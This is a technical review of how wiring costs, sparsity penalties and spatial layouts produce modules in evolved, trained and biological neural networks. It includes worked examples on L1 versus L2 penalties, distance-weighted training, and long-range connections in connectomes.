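A network is hierarchical, in one common sense, when its modules are made of smaller modules. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, tested whether a connection cost produces this too. Their main problem has three levels. The network combines eight inputs in pairs with AND, the four results in pairs with XOR, and the last two results with AND.

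Networks evolved with and without a connection cost ended up about equally accurate, but those with the cost got there in fewer generations and were more modular and more hierarchical. To see how the networks solved the problem, Mengistu and colleagues checked every step of the logic. They counted a step as solved if a threshold on some unit's output separated the cases where the step's answer was true from those where it was false. Networks with the cost solved far more of the steps. Those without it tended to mix all eight inputs in the first layer.

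Modularity and hierarchy were so closely correlated (0.92) that one might cause the other. To test this, Mengistu and colleagues evolved networks with a connection cost while also selecting for low modularity. These networks were no more modular than those evolved for accuracy alone, but they were more hierarchical, solved more of the steps and adapted faster to a new problem. The connection cost helps adaptation in ways that the modularity score Q does not measure.

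Having fewer connections could be one of those ways, because it leaves evolution fewer weights to adjust. Mengistu and colleagues say that sparsity might explain some or all of the faster adaptation. The same doubt applies to Clune and colleagues' result of 3 generations against 65, because their networks with a connection cost were also smaller. The ideal experiment would compare modular and non-modular networks with the same number of connections.

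### Why L1 separates channels and L2 does not

Evolution can select directly for fewer connections, but gradient descent cannot, because the number of connections changes in jumps and so gives no slope to follow. The usual substitute is an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights. An L2 penalty, which adds up their squares, is very similar but affects modules differently.

Suppose that a network has two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, and that each output should copy its own input. In the modular solution, the first layer of weights is the identity matrix, with one hidden unit for each input. A blended solution rotates the two signals by an angle θ in the first layer and rotates them back in the second:

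$$W=\begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta&-\sin\theta\\ \sin\theta&\cos\theta\end{pmatrix}$$

The outputs are the same at every angle. So is the sum of the squared weights, which is always 2, because cos²θ + sin²θ = 1 in each row. The sum of the absolute weights is

$$2\left(|\cos\theta|+|\sin\theta|\right)$$

which is 2 for the identity matrix. At 45 degrees, all four weights have a size of 0.71 and the sum is 2.83. Even a small amount of mixing is expensive, since a rotation of 10 degrees already raises the sum to 2.32. Adding the second layer doubles all these figures. An L2 penalty therefore cannot distinguish the separate solution from the blended ones, while an L1 penalty is lowest when each hidden unit carries one signal.

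The example uses units that add up their inputs. Units that replace negative totals with zero would each need a partner to carry the negative part of the signal. Adding these partners doubles both sums again, so the comparison doesn't change.

During training, an L1 penalty reduces every weight at the same rate, so a weight that contributes little to the task soon reaches zero. An L2 penalty reduces each weight in proportion to its size, so weights shrink more slowly as they get smaller and rarely reach zero.

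However, L1 favours zero weights wherever they are. In the example, the zeros fall between the two channels because the task has two channels. The L1-trained digit networks of Filan and colleagues, whose task has no such division, were harder to divide than their shuffled copies. Qian and colleagues compared L1 with penalties on activity and found that L1 can leave a network sparse but not modular even when the task does divide. A stronger penalty does not always increase modularity either. *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025) found that modularity rose steadily with the strength of the penalty only in networks that penalised distance. In the others, it peaked at a weaker setting.

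### Learning five rules with an L1 penalty

In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained networks by gradient descent on several tasks at once. Each network received two numbers, a and b, written as seven binary digits each, and had to calculate the last seven binary digits of a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). Each task had its own outputs, but all five shared three hidden layers of 300 units.

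To find out which weights served which rule, Shi and colleagues set every weight to zero in turn and measured how much each rule's output changed. For each rule, they kept the most important quarter of the weights in each layer, leaving out any whose effect was practically zero. They then scored how specialised the weights were. If $p_r$ is the share of a weight's importance that belongs to rule $r$, its score is

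$$z=\frac{\sum_r p_r^2-\tfrac15}{1-\tfrac15}$$

A weight that matters for only one rule scores 1, one that matters equally for two scores 0.375, and one that matters equally for all five scores 0. A layer's score is the average over its weights, with more important weights counting for more.

Without a penalty, the median scores were 0.28, 0.38 and 0.28 for the weights leading into the first, second and third hidden layers, so even in the most specialised layer, the weights were about as specialised as if each served two rules equally. A mild L1 penalty raised the scores in the second and third layers to 0.44 and 0.48. A penalty five times as strong raised the third layer's score to 0.88, and doubling that penalty made little difference. The first layer remained much less specialised. This difference between the layers makes sense because all five rules start from the same two numbers but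 end at different outputs. Separate outputs alone are not enough, since the third layer was hardly specialised without the penalty.

Shi and colleagues then kept only the weights selected for one rule and set all the others to zero. The remaining network still performed that rule well but did worse on the other rules. With the strong L1 penalty, far fewer weights were selected, and they kept nearly all of the full network's accuracy on their rule. An L2 penalty of the same strength left much larger groups of weights that performed their own rule less well, and the deeper layers were less specialised. The rotation example predicts this contrast between L1 and L2, which here appears in a network with nonlinear units and overlapping tasks.

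These scores measure what the weights do, so they are evidence of functional modularity but not of clusters in the wiring. The accuracy figures also look better than they are, because Shi and colleagues scored each binary digit separately, and guessing would get about half of them right. However, they found similar specialisation with logical instead of arithmetic rules, with images of digits instead of binary numbers, and in a small transformer.

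Their last experiment tested whether the extracted parts could work in a new arrangement. The rule a(a + b) can be built from the others in two ways:

1. Give a and b to the addition part, round its outputs to 0 or 1, and give the result to the multiplication part together with a.
2. Give a and b to the squaring and multiplication parts separately, round their outputs, and give both results to the addition part.

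Keeping only the last seven binary digits at each stage does no harm. If a is 5 and b is 125, the sum is 130, which becomes 2. Multiplying by 5 gives 10, the same result as cutting the full answer, 650, to its last seven binary digits.

Both arrangements worked without retraining. With the two strongest penalties shown, they matched or beat the full network's accuracy on a(a + b), possibly because the full network had learned this rule less well than the simpler ones.

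The double adder showed that networks often fail to reuse a skill because they have to learn to route new inputs to it. Here the researchers did the routing themselves by choosing the order of the steps, converting each output into a valid input and reading the answer from the right place. The experiment shows that the parts can be reused, but not that an L1 penalty would lead a network to reuse them itself. Recombination also worked in networks trained without any penalty, although their parts were much larger, so the penalty mainly made the parts smaller and easier to separate.

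## What happens when long connections cost more than short ones?

An L1 penalty doesn't depend on which two units a weight connects, but in a brain a longer connection takes more material and energy. To test whether penalising length produces modules, researchers give each unit of an artificial network a position and make the penalty on each weight grow with the length of its connection. In these spatially embedded networks, "long-range" refers to the distance between connected units, not to generalisation far from the training data.

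### Giving connections a length

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing Is Believing*, lay a feedforward network out on a plane. The units of each layer sit at equal intervals along a horizontal line of length $A$, and neighbouring layers lie a height $h$ apart. The length $d_{ij}$ of a connection is its horizontal distance plus its vertical distance, and training minimises

$$\ell=\ell_{\text{task}}+\lambda\sum_{ij}d_{ij}\,|w_{ij}|$$

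where $w_{ij}$ is the connection's weight and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If $A$ is zero, every connection has the same length and the formula reduces to an ordinary L1 penalty. In one set of experiments, $A$ was 2 and $h$ was 0.1, so a weight that crossed the whole layer cost 21 times as much as an equal weight that ran straight up.

The earlier example of two signals passing through two hidden units shows what this changes. L1 favours separate channels over blended ones, but only mildly. Suppose that the two units of each layer sit at horizontal positions 0 and 1, with a height of 0.1 between layers. For one layer of weights, the penalties are:

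| Rotation of the signals | L1 penalty | Distance-weighted penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (separate channels, straight up) | 2.00 | 0.20 |
| 10° | 2.32 | 0.58 |
| 45° (fully blended) | 2.83 | 1.70 |
| 90° (separate channels, crossed over) | 2.00 | 2.20 |

Ten degrees of mixing adds 16% to the L1 penalty but nearly triples the distance-weighted one.

In the last row, at 90 degrees, each signal travels through the hidden unit on the opposite side, so the channels are separate but every connection is long. Rotating back to zero would cut the penalty to an eleventh, but the penalty first rises from 2.20 to 2.21 because the new short weights grow faster than the old long ones shrink. Gradient descent moves in the direction that lowers the penalty, so this small rise keeps it at 90 degrees.

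Liu and colleagues get past such ridges by swapping units during training. Every 200 steps, they pick the units in each layer with the largest total weight and swap each one with whichever unit in the same layer shortens the wiring most, if any does. A unit keeps its incoming and outgoing weights when it moves, so the network's outputs do not change. In the example, one swap reduces the penalty from 2.20 to 0.20. Liu and colleagues call the whole method brain-inspired modular training.

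They tested the method on formulas with a known structure. In one, the first output depended only on the second and fourth inputs, and the second output only on the first and third. The trained network split into two separate parts, one for each output. On handwritten digits, accuracy was slightly lower with the method (98.0%) than without it (98.5%). On two other formulas, the error rose about eightfold and elevenfold but remained small.

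The parts that appear do not always correspond to subtasks. Liu and colleagues trained a network to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59, and it formed three parallel parts that are easy to see in the wiring. When they removed any one part, accuracy fell from 100% to between 15% and 34%, so the network needs all three to add reliably. They compare the parts to voters in a majority vote, but a majority vote should hold up better after losing one voter.

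### Spatially embedded recurrent networks

*Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links* (Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues, 2023) placed the units of a recurrent network in three-dimensional space. In each trial, the network received a goal and had to remember it during a delay. It then received the possible moves and had to choose the one that led towards the goal.

Their penalty multiplies three quantities for each connection:

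$$\ell=\ell_{\text{task}}+\gamma\sum_{ij}|w_{ij}|\,d_{ij}\,c_{ij},\qquad C=e^{\,S^{-1/2}|W|S^{-1/2}}$$

The new term, $c_{ij}$, is the communicability of units $i$ and $j$, which measures how easily signals can pass between them by any route. $S$ is a diagonal matrix of the units' total connection strengths, and dividing by it keeps a few strongly connected units from dominating. The exponential of a matrix $M$ is the sum $I+M+M^2/2+M^3/6+\dots$. The second power counts two-step routes, the third power counts three-step routes, and so on, so indirect routes count, but long ones count for very little. In a chain of three units with two equal links, communicability is 0.83 between neighbours and 0.27 between the two ends, which have no direct link.

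The penalty is largest for a strong, long connection between two units that can already communicate well. Networks trained with this penalty became more modular than networks trained with a plain L1 penalty, and they also became small-world.

A small-world network combines dense local clustering with short paths between distant units. The clustering coefficient is the share of pairs of a unit's neighbours that are connected to each other. The average path length is the average number of steps on the shortest route between two units. If 1,000 units form a ring and each connects to its ten nearest neighbours, clustering is high, at 0.67, but the average path is about 50 steps long. If each unit had ten random connections instead, the average path would be only about three steps, but clustering would fall to 0.01. Redirecting a few of the ring's links to random units greatly shortens the average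 path and leaves most of the clustering intact.

Researchers often combine the two measures into one score:

$$\sigma=\frac{C/C_{\text{random}}}{L/L_{\text{random}}}$$

Here $C$ is the clustering coefficient (not the communicability matrix), $L$ is the average path length, and the other two values come from a random network of the same size. A network usually counts as a small world if it scores above 1. The test is loose, since even the plain ring, with its 50-step paths, scores about 4. A modular network with a few links between its modules usually passes, but passing does not prove that a network is modular.

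The modules in Achterberg and colleagues' networks were spatial as well as structural, with similar units close together. Many units still responded to combinations of information, such as the goal together with the available moves, so modular wiring can coexist with units that serve several purposes.

### Patches of similar units, and why L1 never produces them

In *Growing Brains*, Liu and colleagues used brain-inspired modular training to train a recurrent network on the 20 tasks of Yang and colleagues. They arranged 400 units in a square and added a distance-weighted penalty to an ordinary L1 penalty. About 100 units remained important after training, most of them in the middle of the square. When Liu and colleagues grouped these units by the tasks in which they were active, each group tended to form a patch.

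To check that the patches were not accidental, they counted the units with no member of their own group among their eight neighbours and measured how spread out each group was. They then scattered the important units at random 10,000 times and repeated the measurements. The networks trained with the distance penalty had far fewer isolated units and far tighter groups than the scattered versions. Networks trained with L1, or with no penalty, looked like the scattered versions.

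The L1 result was certain in advance, because swapping two hidden units along with all their weights changes neither the network's outputs nor its L1 penalty, so training doesn't favour any position for a unit. The comparison shows that patches need a penalty on distance. L1 networks could still have modules in their connections, since the modularity score Q depends only on which units connect and how strongly, not on where they are.

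A distance penalty can still affect Q, because some networks need long connections in every layout. Separate groups of units need only short connections once each group sits together, but no arrangement shortens the wiring of a network in which every unit connects to every other. Penalising long connections should therefore also remove links between groups.

The evidence is less clear on whether penalising distance also improves the balance between accuracy and sparsity. When Liu and colleagues arranged units in a square, their networks needed fewer active units and less wiring than L1 networks for the same error. The saving in wiring is unsurprising, since the penalty targets wiring length. When they arranged units on a line, the balance was about as good as with L1, both on the 20 tasks and on a harder set of 84. Spatial patches formed in every case.

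If spatial modules make a network easier to understand, they should also help researchers find the circuit behind a particular behaviour. Nainani (2024), in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this by looking for the units that detect circles in a digit classifier trained in five ways: with no penalty, L1 alone, L1 with distance, L1 with swapping, and all three together. An 8 contains circles and a 3 does not, so Nainani copied the activity of one unit at a time from a run on an 8 into a run on a 3. If this moved the output towards the one for an 8, the unit was probably part of the circuit. Nainani repeated the test with a 6 and a 5.

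Nainani reports that the full method gave better and sparser circuits in less time. This is encouraging, but it comes from one small classifier. Any method that leaves fewer active units should also make circuits smaller and quicker to find.

### Does distance matter beyond sparsity?

Most penalties on distance also remove connections, and sparse networks can have a high Q by chance. To separate the two effects, Zhang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-inspired wiring economics for artificial neural networks*, gave networks trained with and without a wiring cost the same number of connections. They placed 131 recurrent units at random points on a circle and allowed less than 10% of the possible connections. During training, they repeatedly removed some connections and added the same number of new ones, favouring short ones.

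The wiring cost improved accuracy in four kinds of recurrent network and with three methods of choosing which connections to replace, and it could also do better than an L1 or L2 penalty. As Zhang and colleagues strengthened the wiring penalty, Q and clustering rose to a peak near the setting with the highest accuracy, then fell as accuracy fell. Sparsity stayed constant, so it cannot explain the rise in Q and clustering.

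Geometry alone can explain much of this modularity, though. Suppose that 131 units form an evenly spaced ring and each connects only to its 11 nearest neighbours on each side. The ring has about 1,440 links, close to the 1,500 in the networks that Zhang and colleagues drew. Cutting it into five equal arcs gives a Q of 0.57, and cutting it into four, the number of modules Zhang and colleagues found in their example network, gives almost the same. A ring with no task can therefore look highly modular, even though the boundaries between its arcs could go anywhere.

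Zhang and colleagues' ablations provide better evidence. The network had to recognise what a person was doing, such as walking, sitting or lying down. The loss of accuracy on each activity varied greatly depending on which module was removed, so the modules were not interchangeable. But they did not correspond one-to-one with activities, since removing any one of three modules sharply reduced accuracy on walking.

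Distance has a benefit as well as a cost in *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning*. Mészáros and colleagues trained a network of spiking units, which communicate by brief pulses, to recognise spoken digits. The time a pulse takes to travel between two units equals the distance between them, so a long connection can delay a signal until the network needs it. Gradient descent adjusts the units' positions along with the weights. With 128 units on a plane, the network learns 256 coordinates instead of 16,384 separate delays, with similar accuracy.

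Only the networks with a distance-weighted penalty grew steadily more modular as the penalty increased. At the strongest setting, the other networks had stopped using their recurrent connections. Mészáros and colleagues could delete all of those connections without losing accuracy, so their modularity at that setting means little. A plain L1 penalty raised clustering more than a distance-weighted one did. Distance had a clearer effect on the efficiency of the wiring, which was highest when long connections were penalised more.

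### Real brain geometry

The layouts so far were circles, squares or boxes, which researchers chose for convenience. Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases*, used the measured positions of neurons in a mouse's visual cortex. The data came from MICrONS, a project that recorded the activity of neurons and then mapped their connections in the same animal. Shakiba and colleagues compared eleven versions of a recurrent network on three decision tasks. The versions differed in three ways:

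- The initial weights were either random or based on how similarly real neurons had behaved.
- The units sat either on a regular grid or at the positions of real neurons.
- The penalty either had no communicability term or had one of two versions of it. One was the direct version in Achterberg and colleagues' formula, and the other was a modified version.

Shakiba and colleagues name three versions as the most modular, with a Q of about 0.4 to 0.5. These were the only ones that combined real positions with the direct communicability term. Real positions with a plain distance penalty produced less modular networks, and so did the direct term on a regular grid, although that version did become a small-world network. Distance alone therefore seems a weaker cause of modules than the earlier results suggest.

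In these experiments, modularity was also a poor guide to accuracy. The version with real initial weights, real positions and the direct communicability term scored 91.7%, 86.5% and 94.8% on the three tasks. Replacing the direct term with the modified one raised these scores to 98.5%, 88.0% and 95.1%. The resulting network had sparse, highly structured weights, but it was not strongly modular. One of the three most modular versions, which started from random weights, did badly on two of the tasks.

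The initial weights made the largest difference to accuracy. They still helped when Shakiba and colleagues shuffled which neuron received which weights, so the benefit did not depend on matching a neuron's weights to its position. Real neuron positions gave a smaller but consistent improvement over a grid.

*Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* also finds that real brain geometry helps a recurrent network learn. Only its spatially embedded networks predicted human brain activity, and only when they used the true arrangement of brain regions. The effect of geometry was strongest early in training and partly faded as the networks learned the task. The final network is therefore a compromise between the task and the layout, which may be why a stronger preference for short connections does not always produce more modules.

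Wiring constraints can even spread a function out. Sevenster (2025), in *Cortically Embedded RNNs*, placed units according to the shape of the cortex, varied their properties gradually across it, and sent stimuli only to the primary sensory areas. The results suggest that networks solving complex tasks under these constraints can become distributed over many areas. If inputs enter in distant places and the network has to combine them, it needs some long connections, and a purely local module could not combine them.

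### Modules from smooth gradients

Modules can also form without a penalty on connections. Khona, Chandra and Fiete (2025), in *Global modules robustly emerge from local interactions and smooth gradients*, studied grid cells, which are neurons that become active when an animal reaches any of a set of regularly spaced places. They asked why the spacing increases in steps from one group of cells to the next, although the cells' other properties change smoothly along the tissue.

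MIT's *How nature organizes itself, from brain cells to ecosystems* describes a principle called peak selection, in which a smooth gradient produces sharply separated modules when the local interactions along it compete. As a simplified example, suppose that one type of interaction between neighbouring cells favours a spacing of either 30 cm or 42 cm, while another favours a spacing that rises smoothly from 28 to 45 cm along the tissue. The spacing starts at 30 cm at one end and stays there as the second preference rises, until 42 cm becomes the better compromise and the spacing jumps. This creates two modules with a sharp boundary, although nothing in the underlying tissue changes suddenly there.

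Chandra shows mathematically that this happens for a general class of interactions, and reports that the model explains the measured ratios between neighbouring spacings better than earlier models did. The mechanism needs no training and does not measure or shorten the total length of the wiring. Its connections must depend on distance, but this is a fixed rule, not a cost to trade against accuracy. The theory explains how tissue could divide itself into groups that each use one spacing, but not how a network would assign different subtasks to different groups.

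Functional modules can form even in networks whose units have no positions. Johnston and Fusi found units that specialised by context in such networks, provided that the inputs had few independent dimensions.

### Spreading a large model over a sheet

Large pretrained models offer a way to see what a layout adds, because they already have specialised units. AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, started from Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, an open model that handles images, sound and text. They added a trainable mapping after each layer that places the layer's activity on a flat sheet, with all the layers joined into one surface. Then they fine-tuned the model, called Topo-Omni, on about 4,500 videos with the loss

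$$\ell=\ell_{\text{task}}+\alpha\,\ell_{\text{spatial}}$$

The task term keeps the model's answers close to those of the original. The spatial term compares pairs of units within small neighbourhoods of the sheet and pushes the correlation between their activities to match how close together they are. It doesn't penalise connections, but AlKhamissi and colleagues treat it as a convenient substitute for short wiring, assuming that units that respond alike need to communicate more.

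Patches appeared for faces, scenes, written words, speech and other categories, although the training used no category labels. The language part of the model also developed clusters for sentences, arithmetic and reasoning about other people's beliefs. The separation between a cluster's preferred and comparison conditions was 1.39 standard deviations for sentences, 0.54 for arithmetic and 0.15 for beliefs.

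Suppressing the top 10% of face-selective units in Topo-Omni almost eliminated its recognition of faces but left its recognition of bodies, scenes and objects largely intact. Suppressing the units for bodies, scenes or objects hardly affected face recognition. The spatial layout did not measurably reduce performance on a test that requires understanding images, sound and text together. Topo-Omni scored 43.8%, compared with 43.7% for a copy fine-tuned without the spatial term and 43.4% for the original model.

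But the copy without the spatial term matched the response patterns of human brain regions about as well as Topo-Omni did. AlKhamissi and colleagues also note that researchers can find and suppress selective units in models with no layout. The spatial term therefore mostly gathered selective units that already existed into patches. This makes them easier to find and to manipulate as a group, much as swapping units does in a small network, but it doesn't show that a cost on distance creates specialisation. AlKhamissi and colleagues leave open whether training the model from scratch with the spatial term would give a different result.

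### Networks with no wiring to save

Simulated networks need no physical wire, and Adorante, Spieler and Levina (2026) use this in *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* to argue against copying the brain's layout. They trained recurrent networks to recognise spoken digits and hand gestures. Each unit had several memory variables of its own, so even a single unit could do fairly complex calculations.

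Adorante and colleagues first varied which inputs each unit received. A unit might receive only a band of neighbouring sound frequencies, or only movement in one direction, while units in the comparison networks received the same number of inputs, chosen at random. The structured inputs raised accuracy on gestures by 7.3 percentage points in a network of 128 units with five memory variables each. This advantage disappeared when they scrambled the order of the frequencies or positions, so it depended on the inputs matching the task's geometry. It was also smaller when units had more memory variables.

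They then gave the recurrent connections a matching structure in three ways:

1. Each unit connected only to units in its own module.
2. Each unit made 90% of its connections within its module and the rest at random outside it.
3. The units formed a ring, with 90% of each unit's connections to its neighbours and the rest to more distant units, as in a small-world network.

None of the imposed structures consistently improved on random recurrent connections. Adorante and colleagues explain that modular and small-world networks are efficient when wiring must be short. Their units had no positions and no limit on wiring length, so the imposed structure only restricted the network.

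They also tested whether sparsity could replace the structured inputs. Units that received every sound frequency overfitted, and an L1 penalty on their input weights helped. The penalised networks were 1.2 points less accurate than those with structured inputs, a difference that was not statistically significant, but the gap between their training and test accuracy was 4.5 points larger. Sparsity therefore recovered much of the benefit, but the networks overfitted more than those with structured inputs.

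The objection is strong against fixing modules before training. It applies less directly to a distance penalty, which lets training determine which units are grouped together. Such a penalty can also improve accuracy simply by discouraging complicated solutions, as other kinds of regularisation do. Zhang and colleagues' gains may have come about this way, and their accuracy figures don't show that the modules caused them.

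Evidence from the fly's nervous system also supports the objection. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) compares models built from the fly's measured connections with randomly rewired versions. Some rewired versions were more accurate on visual tasks, but only because they had many more long-range connections, which greatly increased total wiring length. The fly's own wiring comes close to the best accuracy possible within realistic biological limits, but an engineer who did not need to limit wiring length would choose one of the more accurate rewired versions.

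## What do the few long-range connections between modules do?

Brains contain some long-range (physically long) connections that run almost the whole length of the animal. If wiring cost were the only pressure on a network, it would have hardly any long-range connections, because distant modules can exchange signals through a chain of short ones. Long-range connections take the most resources to build and run, so animals probably gain something from them that short connections can't provide.

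### Brains use more wire than they need

Kaiser and Hilgetag (2006), in *Nonoptimal Component Placement, but Short Processing Paths*, measured how far brains are from having the shortest possible wiring. They used maps of 95 areas of the macaque cortex, with 2,402 connections, and 277 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, with 2,105. More than 10% of the macaque connections joined areas over 40 mm apart, although no two areas were more than 69 mm apart.

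Kaiser and Hilgetag first kept every connection and searched for a better arrangement of the areas, rotating the positions of three areas at a time. The best arrangement needed 32% less wire in the macaque and 48% less in the worm. The macaque figure overstates the possible saving, because a small area can't trade places with the much larger primary visual cortex without shifting the areas around it. When they allowed swaps only between areas of nearly equal size, the saving fell to 12.5%. Shuffling all the areas at random always lengthened the wiring, by at least 14%, so the real layout is economical, though it doesn't use the least wire possible.

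They then kept the positions and the number of connections, but used only the shortest connections that still joined the whole network together:

| Network | Wire saved | Average steps, real network | Average steps, shortest connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaque | 47% | 1.9 | 2.45 |
| Worm | 97% | 4.0 | 36.9 |

A step is one connection on the shortest route between two areas or neurons. The number of steps rises so much in the worm because most of its neurons are in its head. Nearly all the shortest connections are also in the head, which leaves little more than a single chain of neurons along the body.

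Suppose ten modules form such a chain, each connected only to its neighbours. Modules at opposite ends are nine steps apart, and the average distance between pairs is 3.67 steps. Adding a link between the two ends cuts the average to 2.78, but that link is as long as the other nine together, so it doubles the total length of wire. A link from the second module to the ninth is shorter, yet it cuts the average to 2.56 because it shortens the routes between more pairs of modules.

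Fewer steps mean less delay and fewer chances for noise to corrupt a signal. If each step preserved a signal 90% of the time, the signal would survive four steps 66% of the time, but 37 steps only 2% of the time.

Kaiser and Hilgetag also found that both nervous systems have almost the shortest average paths possible for their number of connections. This is weaker evidence of selection for short paths than it seems, because randomly connected networks were also very close to the minimum. Any network with enough random links has short paths. Having both short paths and little wire is much harder.

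Counting steps also treats thin and thick bundles of fibres as equal, though most long connections in the brain are weak. According to *The highways and byways of the brain*, only 1–5% of the fibres in the middle of the relevant tracts directly join Broca's and Wernicke's areas, two regions important for language. *NeuroCarta*, a study of the mouse brain, found that nearby regions generally have the densest connections, but a few strong connections span large distances. *The specificity and robustness of long-distance connections in weighted, interareal connectomes* (2017) notes that the evidence for path-shortening came from studies that ignored connection strength. It proposes that long connections also reinforce one another, which would make communication between distant regions more robust to damage.

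### Modules that distance does not explain

Besides joining modules together, long connections may form modules of their own, which the usual methods miss. The standard modularity score Q compares a network with one whose links are placed at random regardless of distance. Nearby brain regions connect far more often than they would in that random network, so the method tends to find modules made of neighbours.

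Betzel, Medaglia and colleagues (2018), in *The modular organization of human anatomical brain networks*, used six artificial networks with equal numbers of links to show that a network without modules can have a high Q. The network with eight real modules had the highest Q, but the next highest were a regular grid and a network whose links depended only on distance. Neither had modules, yet both scored higher than networks with two or four real modules.

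Betzel and colleagues therefore changed what counts as chance. In place of the usual term for the expected links between regions $i$ and $j$, they used

$$P_{ij}=\min\left(1,\;\alpha e^{-\beta D_{ij}}\right)$$

where $D_{ij}$ is the distance between the regions, α sets how common connections are overall and β sets how quickly they become rarer with distance. They chose both values to fit the real network. For illustration, take α = 1 and β = 0.05 per millimetre. The formula then expects a link between 61% of pairs 10 mm apart but only 5% of pairs 60 mm apart. Before any adjustment for module size, a short link inside a module therefore adds 0.39 to the score and a long one adds 0.95.

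Betzel and colleagues applied both versions to brain scans of 30 adults, with the brain divided into 1,014 regions. The standard version found four large modules. The new one found 82, of which 31 were statistically significant, and many included regions in both hemispheres. One consisted of four separate patches and resembled a known network for controlling attention and behaviour. The numbers differ partly because the researchers chose the setting that controls module size separately for each version. But modules of equal size were also more spread out in the new version, which the setting alone would not cause.

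The new baseline also changes the apparent role of the brain's hubs, the regions with the most connections. Hubs often connect densely to each other over long distances, and researchers usually describe them as bridges between modules. When Betzel and colleagues took distance into account, they found that hubs tended to belong to the same module. So whether a long connection joins two modules or lies inside one depends partly on the definition of a module. Reconstructing fibres from the scans also adds some uncertainty, because the method detects short connections more easily than long ones.

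### Trading wire against steps

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *Trade-off between Multiple Constraints Enables Simultaneous Formation of Modules and Hubs*, asked how much of a brain's structure two pressures could produce by themselves. They fixed the positions of 103 macaque areas and 276 worm neurons, kept the real number of connections, and searched for the connections that minimised

$$J=\alpha W+(1-\alpha)S$$

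where $W$ is the total length of wire, $S$ is the total number of steps between all pairs, and both are scaled to be comparable. The weight α runs from 0, where only steps matter, to 1, where only wire matters.

The macaque network looked random and had almost no modules when only steps mattered. When only wire mattered, every connection was short and there were no hubs. Over a wide range in between, the best network had a single hub connected to everything, with short links elsewhere. This hub was usually the primary auditory area, which lies near the centre of the cortex but has only two connections in the real data. At a weight of about 0.9, several regional hubs replaced it, often including the real network's largest hub, a visual area that responds to motion. The model's modules and the real ones disagreed there on only about 15% of the areas.

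In the macaque, the brain areas lie in two clumps, so a preference for short wires is enough to create two modules. This preference alone also recovered about 60% of the real connections, as many as when it was combined with a preference for paths with few steps. Adding the second preference mainly produced the hubs. In the worm, the preference for short wires alone put nearly all the connections in the head and gave no strong modules, so the preference for paths with few steps was also needed to produce them.

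The model fails most clearly on long connections between the clumps, which are much more common in real brains than it predicts. In both animals, it predicted these connections worse than random rewiring did. Chen and colleagues suggest that one missing factor is robustness, since a network that relies on one hub has much longer paths if the hub fails.

Rubinov (2016), in *Constraints and spandrels of interareal connectomes*, questions whether wiring cost explains the modules at all. He generated random networks of the mouse and fly brains in which each region spent its real amount on wiring, then compared their modules with the real ones. A score of 1 means identical modules and 0 means no resemblance:

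| Type of network | Mouse | Fly |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest possible wiring | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Realistic wiring cost, otherwise random | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Best score to expect, given random variation | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The networks with the least wire matched better than the realistic ones because a real brain uses more wire than the minimum, and most ways of using the extra wire blur the modules. So we can learn little from the total amount of wire about where the long connections go. Rubinov's test is also harder than Chen and colleagues' because the networks must reproduce several modules instead of the macaque's two. In his networks with the least wire, modules at the edge of the brain matched best, and the intertwined ones near the centre matched worst.

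Rubinov reproduced the modules (0.85 and 0.84) by fixing the total connection strength within each module and at each region. That is unsurprising, since he had put the modules in, but the dense connections among hubs then appeared without any further rule. A hub has many strong connections, and if the total strength inside each module is fixed, the rest must go outside it, often to other hubs. These connections may still be useful, but their existence alone is not evidence that evolution selected for them.

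### Separate wiring does not guarantee separate jobs

Nobody can vary the number of long connections in a living brain while keeping everything else constant, but this is easy in an artificial network. Béna and Goodman extended their experiments with pairs of digits in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, using two recurrent modules that were usually smaller, at 25 units each. The units have no positions, so the connections between modules stand in for long-range ones only in the sense that they are scarce. If a share $p$ of the possible connections between the modules exists, the modularity score is

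$$Q=\frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}$$

At Q = 0.4, there are still about 69 connections in each direction, although each module needs to send only one bit.

Their main measure was again a small readout trained to identify each digit from one module's activity. Suppose that the first module reveals the first digit with 95% accuracy and the second with 40%. Guessing gives 10%, so after rescaling to make guessing 0 and perfection 1, these become 0.94 and 0.33. The module's specialisation, $F_0$, is the difference, 0.61. If the other module does the reverse, $F_1$ is −0.61, and the network's score is

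$$F=\frac{|F_0-F_1|}{2}=0.61$$

If both modules favoured the same digit equally, the score would be 0, however strong their preference. Instead of the readout's accuracy, one of the other two measures uses the damage caused by silencing a module, and the other uses how similar the module's activity is whenever one digit stays the same. By all three measures, specialisation was only weak above Q = 0.4 and rose sharply close to the maximum of 0.5.

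This confirmed Béna and Goodman's earlier result that structural separation does not guarantee specialised function. They then varied the data, the resources and the layout to find out what else affected specialisation.

When the two digits were often the same, either one could be predicted fairly well from the other, and the modules hardly specialised. The modules specialised more when each received letters from a different part of the alphabet, because learning to read one set helped little with the other.

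Specialisation also increased when resources were tight, but which resource mattered most depended on the layout. When each module saw only its own digit, the main factor was the number of connections between the modules. When both modules saw both digits, removing those connections could not hide either digit from a module, and the main factor was module size. The modules specialised when one module had too few units to recognise both digits.

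Specialisation was also higher when both modules fed a shared output than when each had its own output and the more confident output determined the answer. With separate outputs, one module often determined every answer, which required information about both digits. Béna and Goodman note that this is still a division of labour, with one module producing the answer and the other supplying information, but their measures don't detect it.

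Lastly, they found that specialisation changes from moment to moment, which a single score for a whole network can miss. With unchanging images and many connections, specialisation dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate, then stayed level because there was nothing new to send. With fresh noise at every step, it kept falling because further communication gave each module more information about the images. When the digits appeared at random times, a module with no digit of its own to read began to represent the other module's digit.

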